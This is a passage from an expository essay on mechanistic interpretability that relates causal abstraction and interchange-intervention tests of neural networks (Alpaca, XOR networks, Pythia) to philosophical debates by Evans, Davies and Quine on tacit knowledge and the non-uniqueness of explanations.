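The two boundary algorithms did as well as could be expected given Alpaca's own accuracy, while the other two stayed close to their baselines. The boundary algorithms are compatible, since left boundary is left-and-right boundary with one of its checks done as part of the final step. The test therefore compared checking the limits separately with treating them as a unit, and the results clearly favored separate checks.

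Wu and colleagues ran several controls:

- They learned a rotation on the instruction "between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars" and tested it, unchanged, on "between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars". The IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second.
- They put irrelevant text in front of the instruction, and the IIA for left and right boundary fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. It was also 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.
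- On a thousand prices that Alpaca had judged wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71. This suggests that it was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.
- In a network of the same design with random weights, the search found subspaces with an IIA of up to 0.69. That is about the score of always giving the commonest answer, and it dropped to zero in every one of the other checks.

The transfer tests are the strongest part of the study. The learned rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit to one set of pairs is unsurprising, but an accidental fit should fail when the prices or wording change. The evidence against the lower-scoring algorithms is weaker. The search covered the text from the price onwards, but the limits come earlier in the instruction. If Alpaca computed the mid-point of the limits while processing them, it may have stored the result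 at a position outside the search. Wu and colleagues say that a failed search doesn't prove that a structure is absent. They add that an IIA of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

Far more capable models have since replaced Alpaca, and the study now matters mainly as the first to apply this test to a general-purpose language model. Later research investigated the doubt about uniqueness. In 2025 Pîslar and colleagues combined several algorithms to describe a single network, and other experiments found incompatible algorithms that all passed the test on the same network.

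### Evans's states and a network's activations

In the test on networks, a pattern of activations in a subspace plays the part of Evans's state for a word. The two accounts correspond as follows:

| | A speaker who knows T2 | A network that adds from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | The state for "a" | The pattern that stands for a first-two sum of 11 |
| What shares it | Ten sentences | The 100 inputs whose first two numbers add up to 11 |
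| How one tests for it | See what the speaker loses along with it | Replace it with the pattern from another input |
| What should follow | The speaker no longer understands those ten sentences | The output changes to one that the algorithm specifies |

An activation lasts for only one run, so a network's counterpart to a lasting state is its weights. Swapping activations is therefore best suited to testing for the short-lived intermediate results that Davies's mirror constraint concerns, such as the contribution of "John likes".

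Swaps also add to the evidence about single words. Suppose a network has learned Evans's hundred-sentence language. The experimenter records the part of its state that seems to stand for "b" while it processes "Gb", and puts it in place of the part for "a" while it processes "Fa". If the network knows T2, it should respond as it would to "Fb", and treat the sentence as true just when Harry is bald. A network that had memorised a phrasebook would have no separate part for the name, so the experimenter could only move its whole state from "Gb" to "Fa", which would give the response to "Gb".

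Losing a state can show that a response needs it, but a successful swap also shows what the state contributes. Swaps therefore help answer Wright's example of a list with a note about causes, since that list doesn't predict that the swap will make the response about Harry. Swaps deal equally well with Davies's grid, since connecting the nutrient line for "b" in place of the one for "a" wouldn't change any meaning.

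Wright also complained that it isn't clear when two states of a brain count as the same. With an alignment map, two activation patterns in a network count as the same if the map gives them the same value. This answer depends on the quality of the map, though, and distributed alignment search optimises the map to make the algorithm fit.

Another advantage is that an experimenter can make as many swaps as needed and restore the network after each, whereas a neurologist has to wait for injuries. But a swap may put a network in a state that no input could produce. In the example with p and q, the failed swap combined an H1 of 0.45 with an H2 of 0.55, and no input gives both. One could reply that how a network reacts to such states is irrelevant to how it works. This reply has some force against isolated failures, but it is hard to accept as a general rule, because the swap that separates left-first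 from right-first addition will often create such states too.

### Could language models have tacit knowledge?

Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can, by the standard that Davies set in a paper of 1990. He stated three constraints there:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
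- Causal systematicity: if several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism in the system is responsible for all of them. Davies called it a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together have some property in common that makes the system send them through that mechanism.

Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. To be causally systematic, it needs one mechanism behind all its answers about the Eiffel Tower and another behind its answers about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that has memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers. In reply to Quine, Budding proposes using interventions to tell the two networks apart. Changing the common mechanism should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised link should change only one answer.

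Davies doubted that neural networks have syntactic structure. In a network that spreads each word over many units, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs a little from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". He concluded that inputs about coffee have no single property in common, so nothing guarantees that they share a mechanism. Budding replies that requiring an identical property is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get lists that are close together. She thinks this closeness can be enough to guarantee a common mechanism.

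This weaker constraint seems reasonable, since brains are unlikely to meet the strict one either. But closeness allows common processing without ensuring it, so the case rests on evidence for causal systematicity. Budding takes this evidence from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in language models, including GPT-J. To find the activations that mattered most to an answer, they scrambled the network's activations and restored them bit by bit until the right answer came back. They then changed weights at the location they had found, so that the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model's answers to paraphrases of the sentence mostly changed too, while its answers on other subjects mostly stayed the same.

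Budding calls this evidence preliminary and mentions a result that weakens it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in places other than the one the search had identified. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the researchers made it. An interchange intervention is a better test in this respect because it moves a state the network produced itself, whereas an edit writes in new weights chosen to produce the desired answer.

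The argument answers only part of Quine's challenge. It shows how to distinguish a network with shared mechanisms from one that has memorised a list, which is Evans's contrast between T2 and T1. But both of Quine's grammars for ABC have shared mechanisms, and they differ over whether B joins with A or with C first. To choose between them, an investigator has to show that one grouping passes the test and the other fails.

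## Experiments of 2025 that found several algorithms in one network

A network can pass the test for both groupings at once. Take a layer of three units that hold the numbers x1, x2 and x3, and an output unit that adds up whatever the layer holds. An experimenter who suspects left-first addition turns the layer's axes, as distributed alignment search does, until they point in the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Apart from a constant factor, the new coordinates are x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and x3, and the experimenter takes the first to stand for the intermediate sum. Another experimenter, who suspects right-first addition, uses the directions (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 0), and takes x2 + x3 to stand for the intermediate sum. With 8, 3, 2 as the base and 1, 4, 6 as the source, their swaps go like this:

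| | Left-first | Right-first |
|---|---|---|
| New coordinates | x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x3 | x2 + x3, x2 − x3, x1 |
| Base | 11, 5, 2 | 5, 1, 8 |
| Source | 5, −3, 6 | 10, −2, 1 |
| Base with the first coordinate swapped | 5, 5, 2 | 10, 1, 8 |
| The layer after turning the axes back | 5, 0, 2 | 8, 5.5, 4.5 |
| Network's output | 7 | 18 |
| Algorithm's output | 5 + 2 = 7 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

Other numbers would give the same agreement. The network's output always equals (x1 + x2) + x3, and the first experimenter's swap replaces x1 + x2 and leaves x3 alone, as left-first addition requires. The output also equals x1 + (x2 + x3), and the second experimenter's swap replaces x2 + x3. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100 per cent on all million pairs of inputs. The direction (1, 0, 1) gives the same IIA for the algorithm that adds the first and third numbers first.

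The directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are 60 degrees apart (their cosine is 1/2), so a change along one is partly a change along the other. In the table, the first experimenter's swap leaves the layer holding 5, 0, 2, which also changes x2 + x3 from 5 to 2. The usual rules for linear maps, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) states them, require the new axes to be perpendicular and different variables to have different coordinates. Under these rules, the two sums can't be separate variables of one larger algorithm. A looser map with slanted axes could use x1 + x2, x2 + x3 and x2 as coordinates, and the network would then match an algorithm that computes both sums, adds them and subtracts x2.

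Someone who built this network would probably say that both experimenters are wrong, because the output unit adds all three numbers in one step and no unit ever holds a sum of two. The check that showed that BERT stored two words instead of their relation doesn't help here, because a single coordinate can't be split into parts. One could argue that x1 + x2 is still a real property of the layer, since all 100 inputs whose first two numbers add up to 11 share its value, and changing that value changes the output as left-first addition predicts. The same argument applies to x2 + x3, since the 40 inputs whose last two numbers add up to 5 also share its value, and changing it changes the output as right-first addition predicts.

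### What makes two explanations incompatible

This network is hand-built and linear, and trained networks might admit fewer explanations. To test this, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. They took the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if, given certain assumptions, data can determine its parameter values uniquely. By analogy, an explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

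Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm (the "what") and its place in the network (the "where"), which includes the mapping from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and the same strategy for simplifying the network, but differ in the algorithm or its place. The first two conditions exclude harmless differences, since philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon when these answer different questions or describe it in different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues kept the goal fixed, which was to explain what one trained network outputs for each input, and compared only explanations produced by the same strategy.

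However, the definition is so broad that it seems to make even the two boundary algorithms for Alpaca incompatible, although both can be true. It also counts a single algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. Quine would have had no reason to worry about that, because a linguist who asks whether speakers group "took the book" or "the man took" is asking what algorithm they use, not where it is located.

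Méloux and colleagues examined two strategies that researchers use to explain networks:

- "Where-then-what" starts with a circuit, which is a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole when everything else is removed. The researcher then works out what each unit in the circuit computes.
- "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that stand for its variables. This is the strategy of causal abstraction, and its standard is an IIA of 100 per cent.

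Each strategy could fail to give a unique answer in two ways. With one, a network might have several circuits, or a circuit might have several interpretations. With the other, several algorithms might match the network, or one algorithm might match it in several places.

### One network that computes "exclusive or"

Their main example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. For the what-then-where strategy, they chose two candidate algorithms by hand. One checks that A and B are not both true and that at least one of them is, and outputs true if both checks succeed. The other checks for B without A and for A without B, and outputs true if either check succeeds.

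| A, B | Not both | At least one | B without A | A without B | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different algorithms by the same standard as left-first and right-first addition. The first algorithm's two checks give the same results for 0, 1 as for 1, 0, and the second's give the same results for 0, 0 as for 1, 1, so no change of code turns one algorithm into the other. Each uses two checks and a final step, so simplicity doesn't favour either. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity (using as little of the network as possible) could single out one explanation in their experiments.

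They then went through the subsets of units that might hold each check, and the ways of dividing those units' activations into "true" and "false". Both algorithms had perfect mappings, with an IIA of 100 per cent. There were 159 such mappings in all, not counting any that a more inclusive mapping covered.

Both algorithms can pass because each describes only the units assigned to it. The first hidden layer must distinguish all four inputs, since one algorithm needs to tell 0, 0 from 1, 1 and the other needs to tell 0, 1 from 1, 0. The layer of three numbers had also lost no information, so each experimenter could find the sum they were looking for.

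The where-then-what strategy gave much larger numbers. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then worked out which logical operations each unit in a circuit could be carrying out, and found an average of 535.8 possible combinations of operations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The numbers get so large because a unit's activation varies by degree, and someone has to decide where "true" begins. Suppose a unit receives two true-or-false signals, P and Q, and its activation is 0.1 if both are false, 0.4 if only Q is true, 0.6 if only P is true and 0.9 if both are true. If "true" begins at 0.2, the unit computes "P or Q". If it begins at 0.5, the unit repeats P, and if it begins at 0.7, the unit computes "P and Q". Every circuit has several units, so the numbers of readings multiply, though the reading of one unit restricts the readings of the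 units after it.

This standard is weaker than interchange interventions, because an interpretation only has to match the activations that occur in normal runs. Méloux and colleagues analyse one circuit in full and find 24 interpretations. Two of these differ only about the output unit, which receives signals P and Q from the previous layer. One interprets the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P". They disagree only when P and Q are both false, which happens for none of the four inputs, but an interchange intervention can produce that case. P is false and Q is true on the input 0, 1, while P is true and Q is false on the input 1, 1, so moving Q from the second run to the first makes both false. The output should then be true under one interpretation and false under the other, and the network will match at most one of them. Interchange interventions might rule out many of the 45,543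 interpretations. The 159 mappings matter much more to the question of whether interventions can single out an algorithm.

### A second network and 56 formulas

Two hand-picked candidates are enough to refute uniqueness, but they don't indicate how many algorithms would pass. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues listed every formula for XOR up to a certain depth, 56 in all, and tested each one. Four had perfect mappings:

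```
1.   not (A and B), and (A or B)
2.   not [ (A and B) or not (A or B) ]
39.  formula 2, and (A or B)
40.  not [ (A and B) or not (A or B), or not (A or B) ]
```

The four formulas amount to one procedure, with or without a redundant step. Formula 1 needs a unit for "not both" and a unit for "at least one", and formula 2 needs a unit for "both" and a unit for "neither". The mappings assign the same units to these roles, so an activation that means "true" in one formula means "false" in the other. The two formulas therefore differ in their code, like the calculator that stores 22 instead of 11. Formulas 39 and 40 are related in the same way, and each works out the answer and then redundantly checks again that at least one input is true.

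So when Méloux and colleagues tested all the formulas on this network, they found no rivals of the kind Quine had in mind, but the network with the two hand-picked candidates did contain such rivals. Their averages do not separate the two cases. In the basic set-up, an average of 2.70 algorithms per network passed, and each had an average of 2.84 mappings. If other networks resemble the one with the four formulas, some of those 2.70 algorithms are copies of each other in the opposite code or with a step added. A small trained network can match incompatible algorithms, but it is much less clear how often it matches algorithms that group the inputs differently.

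### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers, varying the layers' width from two to five units. The table gives the medians, leaving out networks in which the search found nothing.

| | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect minimal mappings (what-then-where) | 8 | 3,700 |
| Interpretations of circuits (where-then-what) | 38 | 910,000 |

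Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The figures for circuits are underestimates because the researchers could examine only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

They had considered that widening the network might lower the numbers. A wider network gives more places to look, but it may also need a smaller share of its units for the task, which would leave most of the network idle with nothing to interpret. The first effect was evidently larger.

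Giving a network more operations to compute had the opposite effect from making it wider. The researchers trained networks of width three to compute from one to six logical operations at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations per operation fell significantly as they added operations, up to four, but did not change significantly after that. This fits the idea that spare capacity produces many of the alternatives. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks trained on similar tasks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. On simpler tasks, its networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with more and more redundant circuits.

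The result about several tasks is encouraging because the networks that people want to explain perform many tasks. But every network in these experiments still had more than one explanation, and nobody knows whether the trend would resume at a larger scale. The network with the most tasks computed six operations on two inputs.

Imperfect training doesn't fully explain the surplus. The researchers had stopped training when the error was small but not zero. When they trained for longer, the number of matching algorithms fell modestly and the number of mappings per algorithm didn't change. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made no significant difference to either number, though it cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 and raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute one of the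 operations, and these also had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It receives 784 numbers, one per pixel, and passes them through two layers of 128 units and then three layers of three units to a single output. They could not search all of it, so they split it in two and searched only the second part, which begins at the first layer of three units. This part had 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part has any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least that many. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the network has several algorithms, because all 3,209 circuits might do the same thing with slightly different sets of connections.

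### Several algorithms or several places

The three-number layer shows the difference between finding one algorithm in several places and finding several algorithms. Left-first addition is found in only two subspaces, the direction (1, 1, 0) and the plane that contains x1 and x2. The plane works because swapping both numbers also replaces their sum and leaves x3 alone. Finding two places doesn't make left-first addition any less right as a description of what the network does. The difficulty is that right-first addition is also found in the layer, again in two places, one of them the plane of x2 and x3. An experimenter who only swapped whole units, without rotating the axes, would still find both algorithms.

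A search may find a value, such as a sum, in several places simply because the network computes it in one layer and passes it on unchanged to the next. In the network with the four formulas, though, the alternatives lay in the same layer, where either of two units could stand for "at least one". The choice of unit matters to someone who wants to repair or disable a mechanism, because changing one may not have the same effect as changing the other. It matters little for identifying what the network computes step by step, as long as the search finds only one algorithm.

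Most of the evidence from larger networks concerns where in a network a computation happens. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) studies which parts of a language model perform indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, in this case "Juana". The paper reports two sub-networks that both do the task perfectly but share only 4.1 per cent of their parts. It also describes a sub-network of three connections, none of which is individually indispensable. The same pattern appeared with other tasks and with all the main methods for finding circuits.

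Two sub-networks with little overlap might still carry out the same procedure, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives reasons to think this happens. It compared circuits for a single task, found using inputs with different statistics. The circuits had different structures, but those found on one range of inputs also worked on the others, and the connections found only on one range were not needed even for that range. Interchange interventions showed that the circuits' internal states were interchangeable too. The paper calls the apparent division of labour "phantom specialization".

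Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a different conclusion about GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so he argues that they are not one mechanism described in different words. About 41 per cent of the circuits pointed to a mechanism spread widely through the early layers, and 28 per cent to a sparse one in the late layers.

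The two papers could both be right because they varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs and included only circuits that did the task, whereas Mahale's settings produced circuits with ten to ten thousand connections, some of which are presumably poor descriptions of the model. He acknowledges that he tested only one small model on one task. His result is a good reason to distrust claims about a mechanism based on a single circuit search. But neither paper tested two rival algorithms on the same network, so they don't show whether a large model can match two algorithms as different as left-first and right-first addition.

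A network may also use different algorithms for different inputs, in which case the algorithms don't conflict. Pîslar and colleagues described their version of GPT-2 small this way, and found a trade-off between the number of inputs that a combination of algorithms explains and its IIA. A single explanation could correctly say that a network adds left-first for some sums and right-first for others. The three-number network is a problem because both algorithms fit every input.

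### Four inputs and two answers

XOR has only four inputs, so a hypothesis about one variable has to predict just twelve swaps correctly, not counting pairs in which base and source are the same, and each swap has two possible answers. A hypothesis about adding three numbers from 1 to 10 has to predict a million pairs correctly, with 28 possible answers. Wrong hypotheses will pass the XOR test much more easily, and some are bound to pass when the search tries every subset of units and every way of dividing their activations.

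Méloux and colleagues may therefore have found several algorithms partly because their tasks were so simple. Binary variables also contribute, because any division of the activations into two sets will do if it gets a handful of cases right. A variable with nineteen values, such as the sum of two numbers from 1 to 10, requires nineteen sets of activations that all behave correctly.

The three-number network shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It has a thousand inputs and an intermediate sum with nineteen values, and two incompatible algorithms still pass on every pair. More data would not help, because the agreement follows from the arithmetic. The example depends on a layer that keeps all three numbers and an output that adds them. Similarly, a change of code could turn left-first into right-first addition only in a calculator that also kept the second number. Whether large trained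 networks keep such information is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by layer and task.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem might not carry over, but they say anyone who expects it to vanish at scale should show why. That seems fair, since wider networks had more explanations and busier networks had fewer, and large models are both wide and busy. Other researchers have treated the result as a reason to ask for more than causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, calls causal abstraction a necessary condition for a valid interpretation but says other theories are needed to complement it.

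The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. Méloux and colleagues searched only for variables that occupy whole units, and *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers usually consider this restriction too strong for neural networks. A search that allows rotations has more ways to make an algorithm fit, so one that fails on whole units may still pass, as happened with the equality task. The number of algorithms that a network matches depends on both the network and how much freedom the experimenter has in choosing the map.

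## The 2025 proof that any algorithm can be matched to any network

In July 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the alignment map and under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. For addition, these algorithms include the left-first and right-first methods, as well as procedures that nobody would think of proposing. The result doesn't extend to algorithms for other tasks, because the algorithm and the network still have to agree when nobody intervenes.

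The theorem is about the form of causal abstraction that researchers use in practice, where the experimenter swaps in only values that the network itself produces. The alignment map can be any one-to-one function that turns a layer's state into new coordinates and back. Rotations are functions of this kind, but most of the others are far stranger. The assumptions are:

- Countable inputs: one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
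- No lost information: two different inputs never put a layer into the same state.
- Reachable outputs: for every layer and every possible output, some state of the layer makes that output the network's clear first choice, whether or not any input produces that state.
- Compatible order: each variable of the algorithm can have its own unit, with earlier variables in earlier layers and at least one unit to spare in every layer.
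- Success: the network gives the right answer for every input.

### How to build the map

The hand-built network whose layer holds three numbers, and whose output unit adds them, is enough to show how the proof works. Consider an odd algorithm, difference-first, which stores the first number minus the second and later adds twice the second number and the third. For 8, 3, 2 it stores 5 and then computes 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. No rotation of the layer makes this algorithm pass on every pair of inputs. An unrestricted map does, and one can build it as follows:

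1. Number the thousand inputs, counting up from 1, 1, 1. Then 8, 3, 2 is number 722 and 1, 4, 6 is number 36.
2. Give the layer's state on each input three new coordinates, all equal to the input's number. The state for 8, 3, 2 becomes 722, 722, 722. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's variable, whose value one can always work out from the input's number.
3. Swap the first coordinate. With 8, 3, 2 as the base and 1, 4, 6 as the source, the result is 36, 722, 722. No input produces such a mixed triple, so nothing yet determines which state of the layer it translates back into.
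4. Choose a state that the map has not used and from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires.

| Algorithm | Its variable on the source | Output required | A state that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 6 |
| Right-first | 4 + 6 = 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 0.5, 0.5, 17 |
| Difference-first | 1 − 4 = −3 | −3 + 6 + 2 = 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 4 |

If the base and source are the same input, the triple is not mixed, so the layer returns to its original state and the answer is right because the network solves the task. The other 999,000 pairs each need their own choice in step 4. All three algorithms then have an IIA of 100 per cent, but only because the experimenter worked out what each algorithm would do and wrote the answers into the map.

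The assumptions ensure that the steps are always possible. Step 2 needs a layer that has lost no information, and step 4 needs reachable outputs. Countability ensures that unused states never run out. If one state makes an output the clear first choice, so do all the states close enough to it, and there are uncountably many of those but only countably many swaps. When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare units carry forward what the algorithm has computed so far. Anderson's mimicry argument also relied on a system that discards no information, but he had to change the processes along with the code, whereas this proof leaves the network unchanged.

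The same freedom means the test cannot distinguish Evans's two theories. Suppose a network has memorised the hundred sentences separately, with an unrelated state for each. Let the map translate the state for "Fa" into the pair (a, F), the state for "Gb" into (b, G), and so on. Replacing the first member of the pair for "Fa" with the first member of the pair for "Gb" gives (b, F). The map translates this back into the state for "Fb", and the network then treats "Fa" as true just when Harry is bald. So a network that encodes only T1 passes the test for T2. The map supplies the information about which sentences share a word, which is what T2 adds to T1.

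### Which assumptions hold for language models

Text meets the assumption of countable inputs, because there are only finitely many strings of any given length. Networks that accept arbitrary real numbers don't meet it, including the small network in Sutter and colleagues' first experiment. On a computer, limited precision makes the inputs finite, but it also makes the unused states finite. A coordinate stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 values, so it can't hold a different number for each of a million inputs. One could spread the number over several coordinates, so limited precision is more a problem for the proof as written than for its main idea.

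The assumption that no information is lost looked like the most doubtful, since a calculator that keeps only a sum and the third number violates it. Many networks also use units that output zero for every negative total, which erases the differences between those totals. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost surely lose nothing in any layer while their weights are still random. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extends this to trained models and shows that the state at the last piece of text alone loses nothing. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) describes the result as holding for almost all settings of the weights, provided the network's building blocks are smooth functions. These theorems concern exact numbers, so two inputs may still produce states that differ only minutely. But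 they make it unlikely that a language model falls outside the 2025 theorem by losing information about its input.

The assumption that every output is reachable is less certain. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces using far fewer numbers in its last layer, so there may be pieces it can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Andreas Grivas and others, which found that this is possible in theory but rare in practice. The assumption about order excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers, but it still allows many simple ones.

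Language models most obviously violate the assumption that the network does the task correctly. Alpaca, for instance, got some of its price questions wrong. But the construction needs this assumption only when there is no swap or the swap changes nothing. In all other cases the map determines the state from which the network continues, so a network that can't do the task might still pass nearly every swap.

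### The equality task again

The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such maps in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find them. They began with the equality task, which involves two pairs of objects, each object being a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99 per cent of cases correctly. They tested the algorithm that checks both pairs, the one that copies the first object, and a third that checks only the left pair before the final step.

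They tried each algorithm with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the linear map rotates them. The non-linear map is a small neural network that can also run backwards. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

With the non-linear map, the two algorithms that check pairs came close to a perfect IIA in every layer. With rotations, their IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original study of distributed alignment search, which might have suggested that the network stores the results of its checks in the earlier layers. The scores are the best of ten runs, which makes the non-linear map look better, but the method also prescribes searching for a good map.

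Accuracy for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, with all three maps. If the theorem applies, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they had not found it. No two of 1.28 million inputs had produced the same state, so the layers had apparently not lost the first object. On its own training data, the non-linear map reached over 99 per cent when they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, but never exceeded 55 per cent when they used the full training set. They concluded that the map was probably too small to store the complicated function that the proof describes.

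In the third layer, the closest states of inputs that agree on both checks were about 0.0003 apart, while those of inputs that disagree on a check were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. Training had moved the states of inputs that the network treats alike closer together, so the identity of the first object survived only as tiny differences. That seems a good reason to say that the network doesn't use it. But causal abstraction with unrestricted maps ignores the size of these differences, because a one-to-one function can magnify any difference, however small.

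Most worryingly, with the most complex non-linear map, the algorithm that checks both pairs reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a network with random weights. Rotations had stayed near chance there. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In these experiments nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network followed. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues describe a task where they could arrange the answer in advance. The input consists of three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R say whether the first, second and third pair match. Two algorithms compute the same function:

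```
And-or-and:   (P and Q) or (Q and R)
And-or:       Q and (P or R)
```

And-or-and stores the values of "P and Q" and "Q and R". And-or stores the values of Q and "P or R". Neither is a recoding of the other, because each stores the same values for some inputs that the other distinguishes. And-or-and stores the same values when only Q is true as when no input is, while and-or stores the same values when only P and Q are true as when only Q and R are. So they are rivals in the same sense as left-first and right-first addition.

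The researchers trained one network on swaps as well as on ordinary examples, so that particular units in its second layer had to behave like the stored values of and-or-and. They trained another in the same way for and-or. Then they froze both networks and tested each algorithm on each network, with these approximate results for the second layer:

| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for and-or-and | IIA for and-or |
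|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-or | Linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 1.00 | Nearly 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps did not distinguish the two. The training forced the stored values into whole units, which made the right algorithm easy to find with linear maps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rotations would find it in a network that was free to store its values in any way. But it is the clearest evidence that a powerful map can hide a real difference, since the two networks were designed to differ.

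### Language models that cannot do the task

The second main experiment used four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was indirect object identification, as in the example where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example is ABBA because the second person named, Kristi, is also the giver, so the answer is the first name, Juana. Swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to Kristi. The researchers made the swaps in each model's middle layer and let the variable occupy half of the layer's coordinates.

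Only the two larger models learned the task. But a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes, and less well to the two small models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the match got worse because small models saturate late in training, so their states bunch together in a few directions and the information the map needs is harder to extract.

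The researchers followed the 410-million-weight model through its training. It began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA later, and linear maps came close only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The researchers are inclined to trust the linear map more because it scored high only when the model could do the task, but they say they can't make this intuition formal. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

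The results varied somewhat between models trained from different random starting points. Of five versions of the largest model, one never learned the task. In another, the search found no good map even though the model had learned the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the search well enough.

### From existence to generalisation

The test sentences in the experiments above were new, but many of the names in them had also been used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model, presumably because they had learned something about particular names. On the fully trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one reached a fairly high IIA. The researchers write in their discussion that the map fails to generalise to new names,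 but their detailed results show this only for the untrained model.

The theorem's implications for research are seriously limited, because the proof shows only that a perfect map exists. It builds the map from complete knowledge of the network's states and the algorithm's answers, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting. It does not show that a search could find the map from a limited sample, or that a map found this way would work on inputs outside the sample. For the algorithm that copies the first object, for example, the search fitted a thousand swaps but made no progress with a million.

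But overfitting can't fully explain the maps' success either. The maps for the equality task worked on 10,000 swaps not used in training, and those for and-or and and-or-and also worked on new swaps. The proof doesn't explain why, and the researchers list this as an open question. The test with new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, but Quine's question requires distinguishing rival algorithms in a model that has learned it. Nobody ran the test that way, so it is unknown whether the wrong algorithm would have failed.

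### The dilemma

Experimenters who allow only linear maps may miss quantities that a network uses but stores non-linearly, while allowing every map makes any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant quantities linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off case by case.

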